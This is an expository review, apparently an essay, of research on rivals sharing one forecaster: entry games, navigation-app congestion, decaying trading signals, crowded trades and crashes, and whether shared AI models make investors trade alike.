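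In other games, however, unequal outcomes can make people less willing to follow advice. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) found this in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, which tested advice that gave both players the same chances but left one better off after the draw. They note that someone who dislikes inequality enough may rationally disobey, if disobeying doesn't reduce their own payoff too much. The ten-firm lottery also gives equal chances but unequal outcomes, since five firms earn 0.5 million and five earn nothing. Rotating the places could even out earnings in a market that opens every year, but not in one where firms build only once.

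### Route guidance

Navigation apps are the closest real-world test, because they advise many drivers who compete for the same roads. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) simulated traffic in three cities and varied the share of vehicles that followed an app's advice. At high adoption, vehicles used fewer roads in every city and with every service, which concentrated congestion and emissions. A follow-up, *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, found the same effect in simplified settings, so it doesn't depend on the complexities of a real city. Using fewer roads doesn't necessarily make journeys longer, though, if the apps avoid slow routes.

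Extra information can lengthen journeys even when nobody gives advice. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which drivers can take a direct road or go through a junction, which has two roads leading to it and two leading away. At first, a small group uses the faster road to the junction, and a larger group doesn't know about that road. Every journey takes 2.5 units of time. When the larger group learns about the faster road, many of its drivers switch to it. The smaller group moves to the direct road to avoid them, and that road becomes congested. Every journey now takes 2.75 units, although each driver is on the quickest route they know.

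Acemoglu and colleagues proved exactly which networks are immune to the paradox when all drivers share a start and a destination. An immune network consists of one or more sections joined end to end, and every route through a section includes a road that no other route through that section uses. Any other network can produce the paradox for some combination of travel times. Few real networks are immune, but that doesn't tell us how often the paradox occurs. In a response, *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) showed that ring-shaped networks are immune, and that all networks are immune under a different measure of performance. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem, "information" means knowing that a road exists, so the result doesn't directly cover live traffic reports. However, they cite a 1991 model by Arnott and others in which imperfect information about delays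 can be worse than none.

Two large trials have tried sending drivers on different routes. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) describes an app that took account of each route's spare capacity and the advice already given to other users. It sometimes chose routes up to three minutes slower than the fastest, which gave some drivers a reason to disobey, as in the three-entrant plan. Nearly 20,000 people used the app at least once in 2015. Drivers fully or substantially followed its advice on about half of the trips the researchers could assess.

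The trial had no measurable effect on traffic. Too few users were on the same roads at the same time, and congestion was growing as the economy recovered. In a separate model that assumed full compliance with pre-trip advice, delays fell by 2.4 to 3.4 percent if 10 percent of drivers used the advice, and by 21 to 31 percent if 90 percent did.

Google has since measured an effect with a much larger user base. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities. On alternating days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road per city and towards routes with similar travel times. This changed the recommended route for under 2 percent of trips. Median speeds rose by about 2 percent on the targeted stretches and by 0.35 percent on all affected roads (0.5 percent at peak times). Fuel consumption rates fell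 by 0.5 to 1 percent on the targeted stretches. The gains were small, but the drivers who changed route gave up little. Google was testing its own product, but alternating days across a whole city is a good design because it captures the effects on drivers who don't use the app.

Neither trial shows whether drivers would keep following the advice if they understood how it worked. Zhu and Savla (2022) looked at this more directly in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*. They gave 33 students obedient route advice for 100 rounds each, along with a rating of the advice based on earlier participants' reviews. By the end, the rating was near its maximum and the students nearly always complied. But Zhu and Savla had told the students to follow the advice more often when the rating was higher, and paid them for choosing like earlier participants rather than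 for short journeys. The result is weak evidence that people would come to trust such advice on their own.

### Where private advice breaks down

To give advice that its clients will follow, an oracle has to know what they stand to gain. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) prove that it can learn enough by watching whether clients comply. If clients may switch to any action that is at least as good for them, the oracle can work out their payoffs, apart from differences that don't affect their choices. If they always switch to the best action, it can't fully work out the payoffs, but it can still learn to give advice that they would gain little by ignoring. The feedback required grows with the number of clients times the number of possible combinations of their actions. For ten firms with two options each, that product is 10,240. An app could observe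 that many choices quickly, but firms rarely enter the same market thousands of times.

Clients' own information can also undermine the advice. Bergemann and Morris show that the more clients already know, the less a designer can influence them. In the secret lottery, a firm that discovers there are only four entrants will enter too.

Clients can cheat by asking more than once. If the oracle made a new draw for every request, each firm could keep asking until it got advice to enter, and all ten would enter. The oracle can prevent this by giving each client one fixed answer, but only if it can identify its clients. If one firm registers under two names, the oracle picks five names out of eleven, and the firm's expected profit rises from 0.25 million to about 0.55 million. This is partly because the firm has two chances of being picked, and partly because only four firms enter when both its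 names are picked. Fake clients can also corrupt the oracle's data. City Monitor reports that in 2020 a German artist made Google Maps show a false traffic jam by pulling a handcart of 99 smartphones.

Competing oracles need to account for each other's clients. Suppose two oracles have five clients each. If neither oracle accounts for the other's clients, both advise all their clients to enter, and all ten firms lose money. If both do, each can advise either two or three of its clients to enter, with equal probability. No firm then gains by ignoring the advice, and the ten firms together earn 2 million on average, not much less than with a single oracle.

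But each oracle can do better for its own clients by publicly committing to send in all five. The other's clients then do best to stay out, and the first oracle's clients earn 2.5 million between them. If both oracles make that commitment, all ten firms enter. For route guidance, Wilmink and colleagues recommend giving every provider data on spare capacity and on how best to distribute traffic. That would help honest providers but wouldn't remove the incentive to make such commitments.

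A client may also suspect that the oracle is favouring a rival. In the five-firm lottery, a firm told to stay out does best to obey, even if the draw was rigged, provided that five others really are entering. It has more reason to disobey if it suspects that the oracle told everyone but one favoured client to stay out. Bergemann and Morris assume that the designer can commit to a rule. A commercial oracle would need a way to prove that it had followed its rule, such as an outside audit of the draws.

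An oracle that tells rivals which of them should enter may also be organising a cartel. The three-entrant plan fails in a market that opens once, but repetition can make it work. If the market opens every year with no fixed end, each firm can expect 0.75 million a year from the plan. If the firms also agree to go back to tossing coins, and so to earning nothing on average, once anyone disobeys, a firm that disobeys gains 1.5 million once, which equals only two years of the profit it gives up. The firms gain at their customers' expense, because fewer of them compete, and antitrust law may forbid the arrangement. Even the secret lottery raises profits by keeping the average number of entrants below five.

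### Conditional forecasts, counts and noise

An oracle that can't give different advice could still publish a conditional forecast, such as "if k firms enter, each will earn 5.5 − k million". This forecast can't defeat itself, since it's true however many firms enter. It also includes the losses that the original forecast left out. But the firms still won't know how many rivals will enter, so ten identical firms would again decide by tossing separate coins.

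Conditional forecasts help more when firms have different costs and know each other's costs. With the extra entry costs used earlier, entry by the four firms with the lowest costs is the only equilibrium in which no firm randomises. The firms could work this out for themselves from an accurate conditional forecast, but AI forecasters have been weaker on conditional questions.

The oracle could also tell each client how many others have asked the same question. This would help firms choose the right odds of entering, which fall as the number of rivals grows. But asking takes little effort and doesn't commit a firm to anything, so a firm could easily inflate the count. If one of the ten firms made it look like twenty had asked, and its nine rivals lowered their odds accordingly, it could enter and expect to earn about 2.4 million. A public count of firms that had irrevocably committed to enter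 would be much more useful, since the firms would then in effect be deciding one after another.

The crudest remedy is to add random noise to each client's forecast. If the oracle starts from its forecast of 4.5 million and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4.5 million, about 16 percent of forecasts will be negative. Firms that take these forecasts at face value will still enter 84 percent of the time, and an entrant can expect to lose about 3.1 million. Centring the noisy forecasts on zero would make half the firms enter on average, but this is no different from each firm tossing its own coin. Adding the same noise to every forecast would make all the firms enter or stay out together, as if they shared one coin. Noise also hides real differences in demand, which the firms were paying the oracle to find. Some clients could remove most of the noise by asking under several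 names and averaging the answers.

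## Why trading signals lose value once others hold them

Firms in the entry market learned how many rivals they had only after entering, but in a share market the price starts to rise while people are still buying, which takes away the gain that attracted them.

Suppose a share trades at 100 dollars, and an oracle correctly forecasts that it will be worth 102 when the company reports its earnings. Every 100,000 shares that funds buy before then raise the price by 20 cents, and all the buyers pay the final price. If only one fund has the forecast, it earns the most by buying 500,000 shares, which raises the price to 101 dollars and earns the fund a dollar a share. If it bought more, the higher price on the whole order would cost it more than it earned on the extra shares.

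The table shows what happens when several funds have the forecast, assuming each knows how many others have it and places the order that earns it the most.

| Funds with the forecast | Shares each buys | Price after buying (dollars) | Gain per fund (dollars) | Gain of all funds (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 101.00 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 101.60 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
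| 9 | 100,000 | 101.80 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| 19 | 50,000 | 101.90 | 5,000 | 95,000 |

The oracle's forecast of the share's value stays true throughout, and the price approaches that value sooner when more funds have the forecast. The funds care about a different forecast, that a buyer will earn 2 percent, and that one defeats itself.

The funds in the table take each other's trades into account. If ten funds each bought 500,000 shares as though no other fund were buying, the price would reach $110, and each fund would lose $4 million when the price fell back to $102. A fund can protect itself by refusing to pay more than $102, a safeguard that the ten firms in the entry market didn't have.

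A signal can also keep predicting returns after it stops being profitable. Noguer i Alonso distinguishes a pattern that predicts returns from one that still makes money after trading costs, the trader's own effect on the price, and the cost of capital. In the last row of the table, the share is still 10 cents too cheap, but a fund that spends 10 cents a share on fees and borrowing can't profit by buying it.

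### Why some mispricing has to remain

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that competition cannot remove all the profit from trading on information if that information is costly. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any. Prices would then reflect none of the information that research provides, and research would become profitable again.

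In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, some traders pay to learn about a share's prospects, and the rest try to infer the same information from its price. Random changes in the supply of shares make the inference imperfect, because a high price may mean that informed traders are buying or just that few shares are for sale. The market settles where the informed traders' advantage covers what they paid for the information. They call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

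The 2 percent example shows a similar result more simply. If research costs each fund 20,000 dollars, nine funds can break even, and the price stops 20 cents short of the share's value. If AI cuts the cost to 5,000 dollars, 19 funds can break even and the price stops 10 cents short, which makes the price more accurate but leaves the funds no better off.

That assumes the cheaper research is as good as the old. CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) warns that AI systems can test huge numbers of patterns at almost no cost, so they will also find more patterns that arose by chance. If many models trade on the same false signal, their trades can move prices and make it look valid for a while. If the share were really worth only 100 dollars, nine funds acting on the false forecast would still push it to 101.80, which would look like confirmation, and each would then lose 180,000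 dollars. CFA Institute concludes that checking signals may become the scarce skill, though this is an argument about where markets are heading, not a measurement.

### What a seller of forecasts would do

The last column of the table also shows the most that an oracle's owner could charge for the forecast. A single client would pay up to 500,000 dollars, while 19 clients would pay at most 95,000 dollars in total.

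In *A Monopolistic Market for Information* (1986), Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer model a single seller who supplies information to traders. As the traders use the information, the price reveals more of it, and it loses value. The seller can limit this loss by restricting the number of buyers or by adding noise to the information. Traders with a noisier signal trade more cautiously, so the price reveals less. Giving each client different noise works even better, because the errors largely cancel out across a large market instead of moving the price. Adding noise can therefore raise the seller's profit here, whereas it was a crude remedy in the entry market.

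Exclusivity is worth paying for only if the client trusts the seller not to sell the forecast to anyone else. After collecting 500,000 dollars from one fund, the seller could earn more by quietly offering the forecast to a second. A company that sells access to a general AI model has little reason to limit how many clients it has, since it charges for use and takes no share of their trading profits.

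### Crowded trades and borrowed money

A crowded trade is a position held by so many investors that their joint exit would move the price sharply. Stein (2009) pointed out in *Presidential Address* that for many strategies, which he calls "unanchored", no investor can know how many others are entering the same trade. The funds in the 2 percent example had an anchor, because they knew the share was worth 102 dollars and could stop buying at that price. A momentum strategy, which buys shares that have recently risen, has no such price at which to stop.

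Suppose the signal is only that a rising share tends to rise another 2 percent, and that each fund following it buys 100,000 shares. If the share trades at $100, buying by ten funds would raise the price by the full 2 percent and leave no further gain. If five or fifteen funds are equally likely to follow the signal, each can expect to break even, but the price will end up a dollar too low or a dollar too high. The funds can't tell which from the price, because a rising price is their reason to buy.

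Stein's other concern is that each fund borrows the amount that suits it, without counting the harm its forced sales would do to others holding the same shares. Suppose a fund has 10 million dollars of its own money and borrows 70 million to hold 80 million of shares. If the shares fall 3 percent, it loses 2.4 million, leaving 7.6 million of its own. At the same ratio, that supports only 60.8 million of shares, so the fund must sell 16.8 million, more than a fifth of its holding. Its sales lower the price for every fund in the trade, and those funds may have to sell too.

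Profits from a crowded trade can shrink gradually, while its holders can lose their capital suddenly. Buying into the trade is a strategic substitute, meaning that it becomes less attractive as others buy. But once the holders have borrowed heavily, selling becomes a strategic complement, meaning that each holder has more reason to sell as others sell, as in a bank run.

### Three sudden exits

Portfolio insurance was a rule for limiting losses. As share prices fell, a fund sold stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market, in amounts set by a computer model. This could protect one fund as long as somebody else was willing to buy. By October 1987, funds were using it to protect at least 60 billion dollars of shares. According to the Brady Commission, the official inquiry, American shares fell about 10 percent between Wednesday, October 14 and Friday, October 16. Under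 their models, the funds should have sold at least 12 billion dollars by then, but they had sold less than 4 billion. On Monday they sold about 4 billion more in futures, while other traders, expecting this, tried to sell first. American shares lost a fifth of their value that day (Financial History, 2011).

Portfolio insurance can't fully explain the crash, since markets that hardly used it also crashed that month. But it shows how a rule that is safe for one user can fail when many follow it. One remedy is to announce a large sale in advance, so that buyers know the seller is following a rule and has no bad news about the shares.

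Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that bet on narrowing price gaps between similar bonds. By the end of August 1998, it held more than $125 billion of assets, having started the year with about $4.7 billion of its own capital. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how it failed. Russia defaulted on government bonds on August 17, and investors everywhere moved into safer ones, which widened the gaps. Lenders demanded more collateral, so LTCM and other funds with similar trades had to sell, and their sales widened the gaps further. LTCM lost $550 million on August 21 alone. News of a rescue was out by September 24. Fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion. They later wound up the portfolio at a small profit, and many of LTCM's bets had been reasonable over a longer period than its lenders would allow.

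The third case, from August 2007, most resembles rivals sharing an oracle because it hit funds that chose shares by computer. These funds bought some shares and bet against others to try to avoid depending on the overall market. The funds couldn't reveal their positions, so Khandani and Lo studied them indirectly by simulating a simple strategy on real share prices. Each day the strategy bought the previous day's worst performers and bet against the best, on the assumption that part of the difference would reverse.

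The strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.57 percent in 1998 and 0.13 percent in 2007. Over the same years, funds of this general type grew to hold more than 160 billion dollars. Competition was probably one cause of the decline, but Khandani and Lo also cite changes in market structure, better trading technology and calmer share prices.

Investors still expected the old returns, and funds could provide them only by borrowing. In 1998, the strategy earned its 0.57 percent with two dollars of positions for each dollar of capital, counting both the shares it bought and those it bet against. By 2007, the trade was so much less profitable that it needed almost nine dollars of positions to earn the same return, which made it more dangerous.

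| Day in August 2007 | Return at 2:1 leverage | Return at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The wider market barely moved on the Tuesday and Wednesday. Khandani and Lo infer that a large fund or bank trading desk, perhaps short of cash after losses on mortgage debt, suddenly sold a portfolio of this kind. That hurt every fund with similar positions. Many of them cut their own holdings to limit the damage, which caused further losses on Thursday. Friday's rebound suggests that the selling had pushed prices away from their usual relationships and that the strategy still worked.

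The rebound helped only the funds that were still invested. Khandani and Lo added up the simulated strategy's daily returns at 8:1 leverage and got a loss of 1.72 percent for the week. If those returns are compounded instead, a fund that kept to that leverage would have lost about 5.5 percent, and one that sold everything at Thursday's close would have lost about 24 percent. According to press reports Khandani and Lo collected, one of Highbridge's funds was down 18 percent for the month by August 8, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week.

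According to Khandani and Lo, these funds held such similar shares because they had searched the same historical data with similar methods and so found the same patterns. Many also bought their risk models from the same few suppliers.

The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when LTCM was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007, more firms were running both bond and share strategies, so trouble in one spread to the other. The share strategies had also attracted more money and taken on more debt. Khandani and Lo expected another forced sale in the near future to do less damage, because investors had learned how crowded the trade was.

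Khandani and Lo called their first account tentative. Their follow-up with the same title (2011) used records of individual transactions and placed the start of the episode earlier. A brief sell-off seems to have occurred on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, from the open until 1 p.m. From August 8, firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell also withdrew some of their money, which left fewer buyers when the funds most needed them.

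### How much publication reduces a signal's return

Researchers can measure the slower kind of decay using journal publication dates, which show when everyone could have learned about a signal. McLean and Pontiff (2013), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 82 company characteristics that researchers had used to predict share returns. The final version, published in 2016, covered 97 predictors.

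Returns on a trading signal can fall after publication even if nobody reads the paper. Researchers try many patterns and publish those with the best results, so some published signals are flukes and others did unusually well in the original data by chance. To separate this effect from trading by readers, McLean and Pontiff looked separately at the years between the end of the original data and publication, when chance should no longer have inflated returns but most traders hadn't seen the result.

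| Version | Fall before publication | Fall after publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 draft | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| 2016 article | 26% | 58% | 32 points |

Both falls are measured from the return in the original study, so a signal that earned 1 percent a month in the original data would, on the 2016 figures, earn 0.74 percent before publication and 0.42 percent afterwards. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference of 32 percentage points between the two falls to trading by people who had learned of the research. They treat 26 percent as an upper limit on the effect of luck, since some traders may have found the signal early or read a draft. The estimated effect of luck more than doubled between versions of the paper, while the part they attribute to trading changed much less.

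Later work has made the cause less certain. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2023), in *Peer-reviewed theory does not help predict the cross-section of stock returns*, sorted published predictors by the explanation in the original paper. If a signal earns a return because it involves extra risk, investors should still demand that return after they learn about the signal. But predictors explained by risk lost 65 percent of their return after publication, while the others lost 50 percent. The risk-based predictors also did no better than signals with similar past returns that a computer had picked from accounting data.

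In a later version of the work, Chen and his coauthors searched 29,000 accounting ratios mechanically. Those that had performed well kept about half their return after the original sample period, much like the published signals. No journal had publicized these ratios, so publication can't explain their decline. Either luck accounts for more of the decay than McLean and Pontiff allowed, or traders were finding the patterns on their own.

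Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller tested 241 signals in 39 stock markets in *Anomalies across the globe* (2020), and found that returns fell reliably after publication only in the United States. This is evidence against the view that the signals were flukes, because flukes should have disappeared everywhere. Jacobs and Müller suggest that trading on the signals is harder in other countries, so the mispricing survives there. Published signals in the United States do lose about half their return, but how much of that loss comes from crowding is still in dispute.

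### Does AI make signals decay faster?

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, argue that signals now last about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. "Alpha" is the return a fund earns beyond what its risks would justify, and a signal's half-life is the time it takes to lose half its alpha. Their formula is

h(φ) = ln 2 / [θ + δ(φ)], with δ(φ) = Nφρa / λ(φ).

Here θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra decay AI causes. N is the number of institutions, and φ is the share of them that use AI to produce signals. ρ is how alike those signals are, a is how aggressively the institutions trade on them, and λ is how far a trade moves the price.

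Meng and Chen set θ, the monthly rate of decay without AI, at 0.012. That gives a half-life of 0.693/0.012, or about 58 months, slightly below their stated range, which starts at five years. They set φ at 0.7 and ρ at 0.6. For the half-life to be 18 months, δ, the decay that AI adds, has to be about 0.0265 a month, more than twice the original rate.

Meng and Chen list the 18-month half-life of recent signals among their inputs and derive δ from it, so their model does not predict that figure. The formula shows how much extra decay AI would have to cause if it were responsible for the whole change, but gives no independent evidence that it was. The starting rate is also doubtful as a measure of natural decay, because it comes from McLean and Pontiff's work on published signals and so already reflects some of the trading that the model is supposed to add.

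Meng and Chen's formula generally implies that each new adopter shortens the half-life by less than the last, although they say the opposite. If we hold price impact constant, the first tenth of institutions to adopt AI cuts the half-life from 58 to 44 months, while the step from 60 to 70 percent cuts it only from 20 to 18. With the same numbers, alpha would still have a half-life of about nine months when everyone uses identical AI, although they claim it would vanish at once.

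In the model, an AI system retrained on recent prices learns from returns that other AI traders have already reduced, so it measures a weaker signal than the original. The measured strength is θ/(θ + δ) of the original, or about 31 percent with these numbers. A fund that sees this decline may blame a change in the market. When a signal fades, funds also move their money to the remaining signals, which then fade faster.

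In the model, funds keep buying AI even when it no longer raises their profits, partly because managers fear being the only ones without it. Meng and Chen conclude that all AI users together earn nothing after costs, but they show this only for the institution that is undecided about adopting. Others have lower costs in the model and could still profit.

The paper presents simulated and real data side by side, so its best-known figures need to be separated by origin. One caption lists regulatory filings as the source of the data on rising portfolio similarity, but according to the text, the portfolios are synthetic.

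| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| Signals' half-life is 18 months | Input to the model |
| Portfolios became 42% more similar from 2013 to 2024 (58% among AI users, 19% among others) | Simulation, matched to general patterns in holdings data |
| The spread of monthly returns among AI funds fell from 4.1% to 2.9% | Simulation, matched to hedge fund returns |
| The typical quantitative fund's yearly alpha fell from 3.6% to 1.0% | Simulation |
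| AI terms in institutions' annual reports increased more than fiftyfold from 2013 to 2024 | Count from actual filings |
| All of the 50 largest institutions mention AI, up from about 25% in 2016 | Count from actual filings |

Meng and Chen used real holdings data, about 99.5 million positions reported to American regulators, to make the simulated portfolios realistic, but they did not measure any of these changes directly in fund holdings. The counts from filings are real, but they show how often institutions write about AI, which may differ from how much they trade on it.

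Index funds, shared risk models and the general decline in value of well-known strategies could also make portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen propose ways to isolate the effect of AI, such as checking whether funds that rely on text became more similar after the releases of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They describe the results they expect from these tests but give no estimates.

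## Whether AI-advised investors move together

A fading signal mainly hurts the funds that trade on it. The larger worry is that shared AI advice could destabilise whole markets. This would require investors to consult the same few models, their trades to become more alike as a result, and those similar trades to deepen price falls. There is good evidence that investors share models, but conflicting evidence on whether this makes their trades more alike. Most of what we know about the effect on price falls comes from simulations.

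### How many investors use the same models

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62 percent used AI tools for investment decisions but only 22 percent used them to help with portfolio decisions. One provider, presumably OpenAI, had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. EMARKETER's May figure for ChatGPT was far lower, at 46.4 percent, so the two sources probably measure different things. Three providers received 88 percent of the spending by companies that build services on these models.

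Professional investors use AI too, though it's harder to say for what. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites an industry survey in which about 91 percent of hedge funds used AI tools or planned to. That figure would include a fund that used a model to summarise documents but never traded on the model's forecasts.

Investors with different providers may still get similar advice. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its value, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more closely these remaining trades matched. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant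 difference. Averaging the remaining trades across many such models would cut their variance from 0.021 to no less than 0.010, whereas the variance would fall almost to zero if the models were independent.

Seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. The remaining trades also include reasonable responses to trends and analysts' views, so capable models may agree partly because they respond well to the same scenario.

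Kohli uses this estimate to calculate how many independent opinions AI-advised investors hold in total. At current consumer market shares, the number is about 2.0, however many clients there are. Dividing the clients equally among a very large number of providers would raise it only to 3.5, because models from different providers partly agree. Both figures assume that clients' personal circumstances account for 40 percent of the variation in the advice, a share nobody has measured.

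### What happens to trading when ChatGPT is down

ChatGPT's unexpected outages let researchers compare trading with and without it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao were among the first to do this, in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025). SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The effect was stronger for companies with news just before or during an outage, and for companies whose institutional owners trade often, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025).

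*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) used the same approach to look for herding among retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves). The study covers 21 full ChatGPT outages, lasting 16 to 390 minutes, during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 stocks, it compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

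| Measure | Change while ChatGPT was down |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| One-sidedness of retail orders | No significant change |
| Effect of a trade on the price | −15% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Shares also moved together less during outages. Within industries, the strongest common movement explained 14.1 percent of the variation in returns, compared with 20.8 percent at other times. The study concludes that ChatGPT makes retail investors' opinions more alike, so mistakes that would otherwise cancel out push many shares in the same direction.

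But the most direct test of herding found no evidence of it. If ChatGPT had been sending retail investors to the same side of the market, their orders should have become less one-sided during outages. They did not (t = 1.36, with the estimate in the opposite direction). The balance between purchases and sales did vary more from one interval to the next during outages, which the study interprets as a sign of more varied opinions. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because a balance calculated from fewer trades is noisier. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, losing 6.3 percent of 65 independent trades, about the average number in an interval, would raise the standard deviation by about 0.004, compared with the rise of 0.006 that the study found.

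The fall in market-wide volatility, more than a quarter, also looks too large for a 5.6 percent drop in retail trading to have caused. With only 21 outages, a few unusual comparison days can change the estimate a lot. The outage on March 20, 2023 accounts for about a tenth of the total outage time, and its comparison days fall in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when markets were unusually turbulent.

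Cheng and colleagues also found that trades moved prices less and returns varied less during outages, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Dealers who quote prices protect themselves when they suspect the other side knows more, so each trade moves the price further. On this reading, markets were calmer during outages because fewer well-informed people were trading. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with AI's help made share prices more informative in the long run. Their outages fall within the period the later study covers, so the two papers are partly based on the same events.

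Later price movements can help separate the two explanations. The price should fall and stay down if retail selling reflects real information, but recover if it reflects overreaction. In He's data, heavy retail selling predicted lower prices over the next 5 to 15 minutes and higher prices three to five days later, and this reversal was weaker for sales made during outages. That supports overreaction, but most estimates of the difference between outages and other times are significant only at the 10 percent level, and purchases showed no such reversal.

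Other field evidence is just as mixed. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which retail trades began to match AI sentiment about companies almost immediately after ChatGPT's release and stopped matching it during outages. This is clearer evidence that people trade on the model's output. But professional short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had been following the same sentiment for years, so retail investors may have been catching up with better-informed traders.

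*Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percent a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk, while other kinds of fund gained nothing from adopting it. The advantage came partly from the hedge funds' own AI specialists. If a shared model had given every fund the same trades, we would expect the funds' returns to differ less.

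Even-Tov and colleagues found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, as He reports. The correlation is probably between the shares within each person's portfolio, not between different investors' portfolios, which would mean that ChatGPT had been helping people to diversify. It could do that and still make investors more alike, for example by recommending the same diversified portfolio to everyone.

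### Information cascades and common sources

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of human investors, and found that the models herded less than people do. The models relied mainly on their private information and gave less weight to what the market was doing. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer bubbles, but they also found that models could be induced to herd when herding was the most profitable choice.

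These experiments grew out of the theory of information cascades, in which sensible people ignore what they know because other people's choices seem more informative. Suppose that a share is equally likely to be good or bad, its price is fixed, and each investor gets a private tip that is right 70 percent of the time. They decide in turn, and each can see earlier decisions but not the tips behind them. If the first two investors buy, the third can infer that both had good tips. Even if the third investor's own tip is bad, the share is still 70 percent likely to be good, so the third buys too. Every later investor reasons the same way, so others can't infer their tips from their purchases.

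If the first two investors choose differently, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as such a pair agrees. Both are right 49 percent of the time and both are wrong 9 percent of the time, so about 16 percent of cascades go the wrong way. A hundred investors who pooled their tips would almost never be wrong. (In a real market the price rises as people buy, which gives later investors less reason to copy.)

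Now suppose that all hundred tips come from one model, which is also right 70 percent of the time. The investors each follow their own tip and copy nobody, as the models mostly did in Hansen and Lee's experiments. All hundred still make the same choice, and 30 percent of the time they are all wrong. The experiments show that models resist one cause of herding, but didn't test what happens when the private information has a common source. Hansen and Lee also found that the models had inherited some human biases, and investors who use the same model would share those biases.

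Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, give an example of models giving similar opinions and apparently passing them on. They gave ten models from several companies surveys designed for investors about ESG investing, which favours companies with good environmental, social and governance records. The standard deviation of long-run return forecasts was 4 to 5 percentage points among people and 0.7 to 0.9 among the models. On average, people expected ESG portfolios to earn 5.2 percent a year, while the models' forecasts averaged 6.6 percent. Some of the models' agreement comes from the method, since Li and Yu used settings that reduce randomness and told each model what kind of investor to play.

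They then used software that detects AI-written text to examine more than 36,000 stock analyst reports from 2023 and 2024. After analysts began using AI, they became more likely to recommend companies with high ESG scores, and more optimistic about those companies than other analysts were. They became slightly less optimistic about companies with low scores. Analysts chose when to adopt AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. But a general increase in optimism wouldn't explain why the change depended on the ESG score.

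### When similar trades help and when they harm

Similar trades can make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66. AI traders received a noisy estimate of this value, while the other traders bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as AI traders made up more of the market. When all the traders were AI, the price differed from the true value by an average of $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

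Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction 42 percent of the time. All three models had traded in the right direction every time when the commentary was mixed and harmless.

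The false comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures how well the models follow instructions. The market had no trader who knew the true value and could profit by betting against the AI traders, as a well-informed fund might. Ross and colleagues also did not test whether the false commentary had a different effect when the traders used several models instead of one. The experiment therefore shows the danger of everyone reading the same false information, but not how much of that danger comes from sharing a model.

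Even when AI improves everyone's forecasts, prices can reflect less of the information that individual investors find for themselves. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, imagines an investor who visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong. If a model can already estimate sales well from public reports, this news changes the investor's forecast less, so the investor trades less on it and less of it reaches the price. In one of Shimao's calculations, the precision with which prices reveal new private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrived, and to 2.07 after investors retrained their models on the new prices.

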